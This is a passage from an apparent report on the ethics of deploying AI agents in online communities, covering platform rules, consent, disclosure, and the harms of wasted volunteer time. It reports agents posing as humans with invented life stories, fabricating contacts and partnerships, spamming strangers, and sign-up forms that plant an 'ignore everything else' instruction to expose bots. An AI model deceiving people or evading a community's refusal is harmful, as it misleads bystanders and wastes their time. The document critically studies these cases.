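- The account's owner is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.
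- A blocked editor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
- The edits match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

If the account was an article's only significant author, editors can propose the article for deletion, and an administrator can delete it if nobody objects within five days. Anyone may restore removed text, but they must check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

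Editors can remove an agent's accurate contributions along with its mistakes, so the guideline will sometimes destroy accurate work. This still seems fair, because an agent can produce an article in minutes and a careful volunteer might need an hour to check it. The guideline leaves the checking to whoever wants to keep the article. An operator can't gain permission retroactively by making good edits.

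### Rules on other platforms

Few platforms or communities have rules as detailed as Wikipedia's. An operator who knows a platform's rules still can't assume much about what the communities on it allow.

| Place | Who sets the rule | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Approved tasks, but not writing article text |
| Reddit | The company | Run as an automated account, within rules on spam, impersonation and manipulation |
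| r/ChangeMyView | Its moderators | Nothing, since the subreddit forbids bots |
| GitHub | The company | Automated tasks, from an account that a person registered and is responsible for |
| matplotlib | Its maintainers | Help a person who understands the code and can explain it |
| LLVM | Its contributors | Help a person, but post nothing without that person's approval |
| Moltbook | The company | Post and comment freely |

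GitHub's terms require a human to create each account. A person can set up a "machine account" for automated work, but must accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for what it does. An operator who has an agent sign itself up therefore breaks the terms before the agent submits any code.

LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs, lets contributors use any AI tools as long as a person reviews the result before asking others to look at it. Its policy expressly bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, which excludes every agent as this report defines the term. Matplotlib has a similar rule, which is why GitHub's permission was of little use to MJ Rathbun's operator. Although GitHub decides who can have an account, each project's maintainers decide whose code to review.

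A small forum may have no rule about agents, usually because nobody there has thought about them, so the lack of a rule is weak evidence of permission. The operator can write to the moderators and say who runs the agent, what it will do, how often it will post, when it will stop, and how they can stop it sooner. If the moderators don't answer, the operator doesn't have permission.

### Why a community may refuse for its members

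When a moderator turns an agent away, even members who would have liked to interact with it can't. Suppose ten people on r/ChangeMyView agree to debate an agent that doesn't identify itself in the thread. Hundreds of others may read the thread believing everyone in it is human, and some will join in. If the truth comes out, the moderators will have to deal with the complaints. The ten people can accept the risk to themselves, but they can't give away other members' time or trust in the forum. Those belong to the group, so it makes sense for the group to have a way of protecting them.

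People also choose communities partly for their rules. Someone who joined r/ChangeMyView because it bans bots has already made that preference clear to operators. An operator who ignores the ban because no individual has objected is disregarding thousands of members who thought the ban made objecting unnecessary.

The usual objection to relying on moderators' permission is that nobody elected them. On Reddit, whoever opens a subreddit becomes its first moderator and chooses the others. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group faced the same criticism in May 2007, when an editor proposed abolishing it as a "massive bureaucracy" that enforced itself, according to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008). The group survived and tried letting any experienced editor join, but the trial ended after one of these self-nominated members hastily approved a bot that didn't follow the rules.

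Moderators' lack of a mandate matters much more when they admit an agent than when they refuse one. A refusal leaves members as they were, and the operator can take the agent to Moltbook or a private server. Admitting an agent exposes members to something they never chose. Moderators' weak authority is enough to refuse an agent, but not to agree on members' behalf that it may lie to them about being an abuse survivor. The Zurich team would still have wronged people even if the moderators had secretly approved the study.

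Members also disagree with each other. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years called the site's AI rules extreme and reported being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. Their formal complaints had no effect. 42 votes is also a tiny number for a site with more than 100,000 active editors a month, though the discussion was open to all of them.

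These are good reasons to change the rules or apply them more carefully, but they don't give an outsider permission to ignore the rules. Jacobs may well be right that Wikipedia's editors are too hostile to AI, and he could have argued this in the discussion they were already having. Instead, he released the agent first, and the editors had to argue about it while they cleaned up.

### Consent by groups

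Medical researchers have dealt with group permission for much longer. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral origins. The findings about the tribe's origins contradicted its traditions, and so affected members who had never given blood. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. Canada's national research ethics policy now requires researchers to involve an Indigenous community when their work is likely to affect its welfare, and to get each participant's consent as well.

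Communities can also have a say when individuals can't. American rules allow some trials of emergency treatments on people who are unconscious and may die before anyone can ask a relative. The researchers must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and announce it publicly. This consultation doesn't count as consent, and an ethics committee still decides whether to approve the trial, but it lets people object while the plan can still change.

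A subreddit has a much weaker claim than an Indigenous people, since anyone can leave it in seconds and its members may have little in common. Still, the same approach works online. In 2016 the researcher J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of the subreddit r/science, which then had over 13 million subscribers, to test whether displaying the rules at the top of a discussion would improve newcomers' behaviour. Software displayed them in a random selection of 2,190 discussions. Newcomers who saw the rules were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and more newcomers took part.

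Matias didn't ask each commenter for consent. But the moderators could have posted the rules in every thread without asking anyone, and the community got an answer to a question it cared about. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Matias helped to found, has called for researchers to carry out more studies with communities. A hobbyist could work this way on a small scale by asking a forum's moderators what they would like an agent to do. They might want a weekly list of unanswered questions, or no agent at all.

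### When an audit can do without permission

Testing whether a landlord discriminates should not require the landlord's permission. In the United States, civil rights groups send pairs of testers, one black and one white, to ask about the same flat, and the test would be useless if the landlord knew. Platforms sometimes need testing in the same way. A group of American researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles to find out whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade this, so the researchers challenged the federal hacking law that might have made it a crime. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that merely breaking such terms would not violate that law, although a platform can still close an auditor's accounts.

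An audit doesn't need permission from the organisation it tests, because that organisation has power over people and a reason to hide what it does. This reasoning doesn't apply to anyone else, so the auditor still owes bystanders the usual care. The Ad Observatory met this obligation by collecting adverts only from volunteers.

Reddit would be a fair target for an operator who wants to audit its ability to catch bots, because it earns money from advertisers who want to reach humans. The operator could test Reddit's automated detection by running an agent in a new subreddit whose only members were friends who knew about it, instead of running it covertly on r/ChangeMyView. This wouldn't show whether strangers report the agent, but it would keep the moderators and members of r/ChangeMyView out of a dispute with Reddit.

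It is harder to decide what to do when the community itself needs testing. In 2008 the philosopher P. D. Magnus published a test in which he added 36 false claims to Wikipedia articles about dead philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, and he removed the rest. The result was worth knowing because millions of people rely on Wikipedia, but for two days readers could have come across his false claims.

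Companies that hire people to break into their own networks tell a few managers about the test, but not the staff who are supposed to notice the break-in. The Minnesota researchers could likewise have told one senior Linux maintainer about their faulty patches, and an operator who wants to test a forum's defences can tell one moderator.

That won't work if the moderators themselves are under suspicion, for example of quietly deleting posts that criticise them. An auditor then has a good case for going ahead without permission, but hardly needs a covert agent, because they can post honest criticism from their own account and record which posts disappear.

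## Disclosure, deception and false identity

Even with the moderators' permission, an operator has to decide what the agent will tell the people it meets. Disclosure means telling them that the account is an AI and, in the fuller sense, who runs it. Operators can fall short of this in four ways, which people often lump together as "posing as a human". The agent may not mention that it's an AI, may deny it when asked, or may claim to be a particular sort of person, such as a nurse or a father of two. The operator may also stay anonymous.

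### Four kinds of concealment

Silence about being an AI is the mildest of the four. It still matters, because someone who writes three paragraphs to comfort a stranger might not do so for a program. But a reader who wonders can ask, and an honest answer fixes most of the problem. Silence is also more misleading in some places than in others. Nobody on Moltbook should assume that an account is human, whereas r/ChangeMyView bans bots, so posting there implies that a person is writing.

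Hiding who operates an agent is usually worse than hiding that the account is an agent, although the damage comes later. Someone has to be reachable when the agent gets things wrong or won't stop posting. A labelled agent that nobody can get switched off is more trouble than an unlabelled one whose operator answers complaints within the hour. The operator can still use a pseudonym, as many people do online, and doesn't owe strangers a legal name. Bystanders can't rely on the agent to put them in touch with its operator, because it may not know how to reach that person or may reveal too much, as TomWikiAssist did when it gave Wikipedia's editors its operator's full name.

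It is even worse for an agent to deny being a bot. A person who sincerely asks "are you a bot?" has shown that the answer matters to them, and asking is the simplest way they have to find out. If the agent says no, they will probably trust it more than if they had never asked.

A false human identity is the worst of the four, at least when it gives people a reason to believe the account or confide in it. A made-up first name does little harm, but a false claim to be a doctor makes bad medical advice more convincing. An invented history of abuse, like those in the Zurich study, may lead real survivors to share things they would never tell a program. An invented life can also deceive everyone who reads about it, whereas a denial mainly deceives the person who asked.

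There is some evidence that other people also judge lies more harshly than silence. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016), a paper on using bots to act secretly on an experimenter's behalf, cites surveys in which researchers and participants found explicit deception less acceptable than leaving something out. Those surveys concerned economics experiments, so they support only the part of the ranking that treats lying as worse than silence.

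Krafft and colleagues also take a strict view of what counts as a lie. They argue that a bot expressing love for someone is lying because it feels no love, and that even a bot that upvotes random posts falsely signals preferences. On this view, an agent that writes "I love this rose" is deceiving people. Labeling the agent as a program prevents most such deception, because readers who know what it is can treat the remark as a figure of speech.

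### An invented past on Reddit

In the autumn of 2020, an account called thegentlemetre posted about once a minute for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a subreddit with over 30 million users. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, generated its answers. Many were harmless, and the most popular was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. The account also posted on r/AskScience, and some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes, according to *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020).

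A Reddit user asked formerly suicidal people for advice. A GPT-3 bot's account replied that it had often felt like killing itself and that its parents' support had stopped it. When The Next Web published *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies.

The writer Philip Winston became suspicious of the account's speed and thought its prose resembled GPT-3's. Another Reddit user recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3, and found the label "Phil. AI:" left in one of the comments. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the text came from the app and began repairing its bot detection. The account then stopped posting.

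Hundreds of the comments stayed on the site. The operator seems never to have come forward, so the people who had written kind replies to a supposed survivor received no explanation or apology.

The operator may not have planned the false identity. GPT-3 had learned from text written by people, so when a question called for the experience of someone who had been suicidal, it wrote what such a person might write. An agent could do the same today, even if its personality file says nothing about pretending to be human. An operator who doesn't want the agent to invent a life has to forbid it explicitly and read what the agent posts.

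### A thousand comments on Medicaid

A year earlier, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had sent machine-written comments to a US government consultation. He had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into gathering good public comments, and wanted federal agencies to understand how easily bots could swamp them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

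*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an experiment on a public consultation about Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The experiment used a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, trained further on comments from 21 similar consultations. Weiss read about 2,000 of the generated comments, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days in October 2019. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. The website started blocking Weiss's computer after 897 submissions, so the program sent the rest through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

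Weiss had planned the disclosure in advance. Each comment ended with one of ten short tags, so the agency could identify it once it knew what to look for. On 4 November, the first business day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency, identified every comment and formally withdrew them all. The agency was supportive and could set the comments aside before deciding on Idaho's plan. Weiss also had more guidance than most hobbyists, because Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney had advised on how to run the experiment ethically, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023).

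Weiss then tested whether people could tell the machine-written comments from the human ones. The 108 participants had all passed a short test with more obvious examples. They labelled 31% of the machine-written comments and 33% of the human ones as bots, so they did no better than chance. Weiss had chosen the machine comments by hand, which made the task harder. Even so, the model was one of the weaker ones of 2019, and bystanders cannot be relied on to recognise the output of a current one.

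The experiment's main flaw was that many comments described invented people. One claimed to be from a social worker of over 35 years, and another from a diabetic parent worried about paying for the family's medicine. The comments were public, so for up to nine days anyone reading them could have taken these people for real Idahoans. Weiss was already discarding about half of what the model wrote and could have discarded the comments with invented people too. That might have made it easier to tell that a program wrote the rest, since all the participants who saw a comment beginning "As a physician and health educator" thought it was human. But it would not have affected the finding that the website would accept a thousand comments from a program.

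### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the forum 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. He called the model GPT-4chan and used it to run ten bots on the same board. They posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, roughly 10% of everything on /pol/ (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*).

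The bots seemed to be posting from the Seychelles, and users started threads to work out who was behind them. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Others guessed that it was a bot, but some users doubted this because the replies seemed too human. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots. People on 4chan often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture.

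Kilcher revealed the project in a video and released the model for anyone to download. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, accused him of performing human experiments "without informing users, without consent or oversight". Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, according to The Gradient (2022), and 360 people had signed it by early July.

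The letter accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as to help detect it, but condemned Kilcher for using the model to post such text deceptively, without identifying the accounts as bots. The signatories included Amy Bruckman, who would later call the Zurich study the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* took Kilcher's side and accused the signatories of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" towards a single independent researcher.

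Kilcher called the project a prank. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), he said that "both bots and very bad language are completely expected on /pol/". *The worst AI ever* quotes him telling another reporter that he was a YouTuber and not an academic. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer started on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Kilcher asked for a concrete instance of harm that people couldn't have caused with other available models. But he told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all.

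Krafft and colleagues partly support Kilcher's point about expectations. They recommend using bots only in communities that already have them, so that an experiment doesn't expose people to anything new. But they also say that the bots should behave like ordinary users and should not post offensive material. Kilcher's ten bots together wrote a tenth of the board's posts, which is not ordinary behavior. And /pol/'s users knew that bots existed but not which accounts were bots, as their long threads about the Seychelles show.

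The fact that Kilcher was a YouTuber explains why no ethics committee reviewed the plan. It has no bearing on whether he misled people.

### Would disclosure ruin the experiment?

Disclosing that an account is automated would sometimes defeat the experiment. Weiss wanted to know whether people could recognise machine-written comments, and a note saying "a program wrote this" would have given them the answer. Krafft and colleagues make a similar point about bots used as confederates, since many of these experiments are convincing only if people take the bots for human users.

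In such cases the operator can often disclose later. This worked well for Weiss because the delay was short, the list of comments was complete and the agency could still undo their effect. Krafft and colleagues suggest announcing the deception on the bot's profile once the experiment is over. That is better than nothing, but people who met the bot in a discussion have little reason to check its profile later.

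Late disclosure also causes harm that early disclosure avoids. Economists generally forbid deception in experiments, mainly because people who learn that researchers trick them will behave differently in later studies. Deception can also change how people behave in an online community. After Kilcher removed the bots from /pol/, users kept accusing each other of being bots. On a support forum, users could direct that suspicion at someone asking for help.

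A hobbyist who isn't measuring anything can't use this defence, because labelling the bot wouldn't spoil any results. According to The Gradient, Kilcher first planned to write a paper about the bots as a kind of Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a human, but dropped the idea. He kept logs and offered them to researchers, who might still have learned something from them. But because he had no study planned, the secrecy mostly served the video.

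People may well behave less naturally around a labelled agent, but most of what hobbyists want to know doesn't depend on that. For example, a label doesn't make it harder to find out whether an agent can diagnose a sick tomato plant. People can also take text seriously when they know an AI wrote it, as the Yale and Columbia experiment with an openly persuasive chatbot showed. Those people had volunteered to use the chatbot, so a labelled agent on a forum may get a cooler reception. If members ignore it, the operator has learned that they don't want to talk to an AI, and removing the label would only trick them into doing so.

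### Why a label doesn't replace permission

Suppose someone runs an agent that answers questions on a gardening forum, with or without labeling it as an AI and with or without the moderators' agreement.

| | Moderators agreed | Moderators did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled** | Members know an AI is answering, and moderators can set limits | Members know an AI is answering, but volunteers must deal with posts they never wanted |
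| **Unlabelled** | Moderators know, but members may think they are talking to a gardener | Members may think they are talking to a gardener, and moderators don't know there is an agent to control |

A label helps whether or not the moderators have agreed to the agent, because a moderator who doesn't want it can remove a labelled post in seconds without first working out what wrote it. But the label doesn't make the agent welcome. Someone still has to find the posts and check whether the advice about pesticides is dangerous, and the members who already answer questions there may not want the competition. TomWikiAssist was in this position after it admitted to being an AI.

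Moderators' permission to run an unlabelled agent isn't enough, because members who would have ignored an AI's advice may follow it if they don't know it comes from one. An exception is a test that members have agreed to in advance, knowing that some accounts will be agents.

### When honesty gets an agent blocked

Platforms may treat a labelled AI agent no better than a hidden one. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. In the first, signed "Tenner", the sender wrote that its operator had given it $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

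Tenner wrote that it identified itself as an AI in the first line of every post, but that this made no difference. Several sites stopped it with CAPTCHAs, and GitHub refused its connection because it came from a data centre. Hacker News let it register and then hid its posts. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled", it complained, and concluded that the whole design encouraged concealment.

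The email is weak evidence of how platforms treat agents in general, because it describes only one attempt and may not have come from an AI. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be one, Schneier replied "Possibly", though he thought both messages read like AI writing. The agent's disclosure was also incomplete, since bystanders need to know who operates an agent and the email didn't include that.

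Still, the complaint is partly right. A declaration can't help an agent pass a CAPTCHA, because the CAPTCHA comes before the agent has posted anything. A label also helps anyone who wants to block agents, while an unlabeled agent may go unnoticed for months. An operator who cares only about keeping an account running therefore has a reason to leave the label off.

But some of these obstacles came from the experiment's own rules. Tenner couldn't use its operator's identity, so it had to sign up by itself. A person could have registered the accounts, solved the CAPTCHAs and labelled the agent. GitHub allows labelled agents through machine accounts, and Wikipedia does so through bot approvals. Other obstacles had nothing to do with AI. One forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old, a rule that would have applied to a human newcomer too.

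The second email shows the problem from a community's side. Its writer, another self-described agent, had looked at the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Of the 257 forums that required an application, eight had hidden or planted an instruction meant for language models. The largest of the eight told bots to ignore everything else and answer 24+24, so an agent that replied "48" would reveal itself. Another wrote its instruction in invisible characters and stated that it would reject AI-generated applications. This forum would presumably reject an honest agent too, and it is entitled to. An operator who responds by hiding that the applicant is an AI is evading a refusal of permission, however unhelpful the sign-up process may be.

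In a discussion on Schneier's blog about how to reward honesty, one reader suggested letting agents make a tiny payment or solve a computing puzzle instead of a CAPTCHA. This would make mass spam more expensive, but a hidden agent could do either as easily as a labelled one. A platform would encourage disclosure more by giving labelled agents something hidden ones couldn't get, such as a section where they may post within a daily limit, while continuing to ban hidden agents elsewhere. Communities that want no agents could leave that section out.

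## Harm, wasted time and the case for benefit

On Christmas Day 2025 Rob Pike, who helped design the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for four decades of work. It carried the name of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, a link to the project running the agent, and a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. This was more disclosure than most operators give, but Pike was still furious. An agent that discloses that it is an AI can still do harm, most often by taking up the time of people who wanted nothing from it.

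### Types of harm

The most serious harm is to named people. An agent can distress them or damage their reputations, as MJ Rathbun's attack on a matplotlib maintainer showed. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. In November 2026, J. Nathan Matias, who ran the r/science experiment on displaying a forum's rules, was still looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected deliberate and accidental cases to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting them (Matias, 2026).

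Lost time is a smaller but much more common harm. A volunteer who spends twenty minutes on an agent's useless bug report has lost that time even if they aren't upset about it.

Damage to a community's trust affects people who never interacted with the agent. Once a forum's members learn that some of the strangers they answered were programs, they may ask people to prove that their true stories are real.

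Agents can also make it harder for later contributors to take part in a project. When Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the University of Minnesota from contributing to Linux, the ban covered researchers who had nothing to do with the faulty patches. Newcomers to open source now face a similar problem. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose found in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) that a bot on the popular transformers project flags code from new GitHub accounts as possible AI spam. This can include code that a student wrote by hand for a first contribution.

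### Did people leave r/ChangeMyView?

r/ChangeMyView is a good place to check whether covert agents damage trust, but there seems to be no study of whether its members posted less, awarded fewer deltas or accused each other of being bots more often after the moderators revealed the Zurich experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed what the covert accounts had written, not how the community behaved afterwards. Many members were angry, but we can't infer from that whether they left.

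A researcher could still check by comparing the subreddit with similar forums before and after April 2025, because posts and deltas are public and dated. The result would be hard to interpret, since people were becoming more suspicious of AI text everywhere that year.

The closest evidence comes from a laboratory. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive to manipulate them. By the end of the debriefing they trusted AI in general less than at the start, whether or not they had seen warnings about the manipulation during the conversation. Both groups met a manipulative agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the manipulation itself. Becoming warier of AI may also do people good. The drop was in trust in AI, whereas r/ChangeMyView stood to lose its members' trust in each other.

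### The AI Village

The email Pike received came from the AI Village, a project that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Sage has a team and donors and spends about $10,000 a month on the Village, so it isn't a hobbyist. But its agents do much the same things as hobbyists' agents, and it publishes their activity in far more detail. Each agent has a computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others. The team usually sets a new goal each week and then mostly watches.

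The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty in October 2025 and to create a popular puzzle game in November. Over two weeks that autumn, the Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained factual errors, including made-up partnerships with charities and false claims about who was using the game. The project's blog described the emails as "sent", but Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that only dozens got through, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The timeline on AI Digest, Sage's website, records more than 50 emails to charities and no replies.

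On 22 December Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, gave the agents a new goal, "random acts of kindness". He asked for as many as they could manage by the end of the week, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. The agents started sending thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. They developed a strict procedure for verifying that Gmail had sent each message, but a sent message was not evidence that anyone appreciated it. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals an author's email even if their profile hides it.

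AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by another Claude model, counts 157 acts by Christmas Day. It mentions one confirmed warm reply, from Laurie Blake, who has a chair-caning business, so about one of those acts counts as a kindness under Binksmith's rule.

Pike replied with a string of expletives on the social network Bluesky. The developer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to discuss this among themselves. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, just wrote "Stop."

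On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, so 37 minutes after the first instruction he banned those too, along with comments on GitHub. Without the second ban, the agents would have bothered the projects' maintainers instead of email recipients.

Sage later tightened its rules, and agents must now ask a human before contacting people or posting on sites meant for people, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. The team approves a request only if it expects the message to be of substantial value to the recipient, because it had found that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. An agent whose request is refused is only told not to go ahead, so the rule still relies on the agent obeying.

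### Willison and Binksmith

Simon Willison used the project's public logs to work out how the email to Pike came about. The team's November blog post had focused on the errors in the agents' emails. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) replied that this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. He objected to letting them email strangers without human review, and thought that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. He also criticised the signature, which had led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had nothing to do with.

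Binksmith answered that the project's purpose is to see how agents handle real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that they need email accounts for this. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quotes him as calling such observation "generally valuable and important". Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first started emailing charities.

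He was probably right that each person lost little time, since anyone can delete a thank-you note in seconds. But he also said that the team hadn't really grappled with the problem until then, which is a weak excuse because the team had published a post about the autumn emails on 21 November. A month later it gave the same kind of agents a goal that rewarded volume, and set no limit on whom they could contact. The need to test agents on real tasks doesn't do much to justify the emails either, because a task like running a shop requires an agent to answer customers but not to thank Rob Pike.

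Willison's rule is slightly too strict if it means that a person must approve every message. Sage's current system lets agents reply freely to people who contacted them first, which seems reasonable. But Sage's position on messages to strangers is now close to Willison's.

Pike had once run his own bot experiment with Mark V. Shaney, an early program he designed, which posted to a Usenet group for single people. It picked each word based on which words had followed the previous two in earlier posts. Many readers took it for a person, according to Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*. The program was more misleading than the email Pike received, but only a few people at the time could have built one. Today anyone with a spare computer can run an agent, so even small burdens on strangers can add up.

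### When small costs add up

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. They assume an unwanted message takes two minutes to read and dismiss, and each operator runs one agent that sends 100 of them. The last row assumes the agents send code or bug reports, which take half an hour each to check.

| Minutes per message | Messages per agent | Operators | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
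| 2 | 100 | 1 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,333 hours |
| 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 hours |

The second row comes to nearly two years of full-time work, and the third to almost thirty. No single operator sees either total, because each has used only an afternoon of other people's time, at two minutes a message.

The wasted time may also fall on a small group. If the 100,000 messages in the second row all went to the same 500 well-known programmers, each would get 200 and lose almost seven hours. Agents built on similar models tend to choose similar people to contact. On Christmas Eve, one of the Village's agents emailed Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript. The next day, a different agent listed both men as candidates for its next thank-you note.

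Ethics committees apply the "minimal risk" standard to each person separately, so a two-minute email meets it however many people receive it. A committee can consider the total time when it weighs a study's risks against its value, but only for one study at a time. The programmers would still lose their seven hours even if a thousand committees each correctly approved one of these agents.

Adding up minutes exaggerates the harm, because a thousand people who each lose two minutes are not as badly off as one person who loses 33 hours. The operator still needs the total to judge whether the experiment is worth running. If an agent uses three hours of strangers' time to answer a question the operator could have settled by reading its drafts, the experiment isn't justified, even if no stranger minds very much.

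### What AI contributions cost maintainers

The best data on actual harm and wasted time come from open-source software, because GitHub keeps a public record of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainer has to review. The data cover AI-made contributions in general, both from agents and from people who pasted in code from a chatbot, and none of the studies below separates out hobbyists' agents.

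Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop or spam. The monthly count was no higher than five until August 2025, but it reached 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May. Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786, and 14% had disclosed the use of AI from the start.

These pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which had sent only one. The transformers project received 454 of them, from 298 accounts. Most of those contributors probably felt they had asked little of anyone.

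The study found flagged pull requests in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects received 42% of them. But the search missed any bad contribution that a maintainer closed without labelling it. Some of the increase may also reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Maintainers typically closed the rejected requests within about six hours, but that figure doesn't show how long anybody worked on them.

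*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the effect of low-quality AI-generated contributions on open-source projects to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. Across 294 projects, pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. Some contributors submitted AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

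Agents can also waste maintainers' time after a promising start. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests written by agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them almost at once, but agents frequently abandoned the work when a maintainer gave feedback that called for judgement, so the effort spent on that feedback was wasted.

Other figures are more encouraging and indicate that a great deal of AI-made code is good enough to accept. AI World (2026) found that across a million projects, the share of pull requests co-authored by an AI agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while the share that maintainers rejected fell. CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts cloud-computing software, reported that most maintainers put AI-generated code through their normal review and that fewer than 4% of respondents worked under a ban.

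Good contributions take time to review too, as the data-transfer tool curl shows. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried banning and publicly shaming people who sent worthless AI-written security reports. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports because it received too much slop, according to the Linux news site LWN. As a result, honest researchers no longer got paid either.

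Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI and most were very good, but they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15 or 16% described a real vulnerability, and many others described ordinary bugs. In May the team was getting more than one report a day. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

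In 2025, each report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. If that still holds, one report a day means between an hour and a half and twelve hours of work a day for the team. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers could have found the same ones, so the work is worthwhile for everyone who uses curl, even though it falls on only seven people.

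### Do agents behave differently in the open?

People who release agents in public often say, with some justification, that closed tests miss too much. Standard tests give a model a narrow task in a controlled setting, whereas an agent with an email account may run for weeks and encounter people its operator didn't anticipate. Shapira and colleagues criticise existing safety tests as too constrained and too rarely set in messy social situations. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes growing interest in studying groups of agents over long periods in rich environments, with the AI Village as an example.

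The Village has produced surprises. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and convinced all the other agents that it existed. They lost more than eight hours as a result. The team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent stated that it would make something up and then did.

None of this required contact with strangers, though. The contact list spread through the agents' own group chat, and the 64 fabrications turned up in the project's records. The false claims to charities were already in the draft emails, so the team could have found them by reading the drafts without sending them. Sending the emails could only add information about how people respond, and the charities didn't reply. Shapira and colleagues created a messy social setting by inviting twenty researchers to cause trouble.

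Some questions can only be answered by involving strangers, such as whether the public will buy from an agent's shop. Even then, people can choose whether to take part, as they could when the Village's agents made about $200 selling merchandise and gained 98 newsletter subscribers.

Tekofsky acknowledges that the project runs only one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so it can show that something is possible but not how often it happens or why. In a discussion of *Season recap of the Village*, a commenter who appears to be on the team said the project was not primarily novel research but a more accessible way of presenting what agents can do. Public education is a benefit, but it doesn't seem to require sending people unsolicited emails.

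### "Malicious actors already do this"

The Zurich researchers defended their experiment partly by arguing that people with worse motives were probably manipulating forums already. This is likely true, but adding another covert agent doesn't remove the existing ones, and it gives the forum's members one more to deal with.

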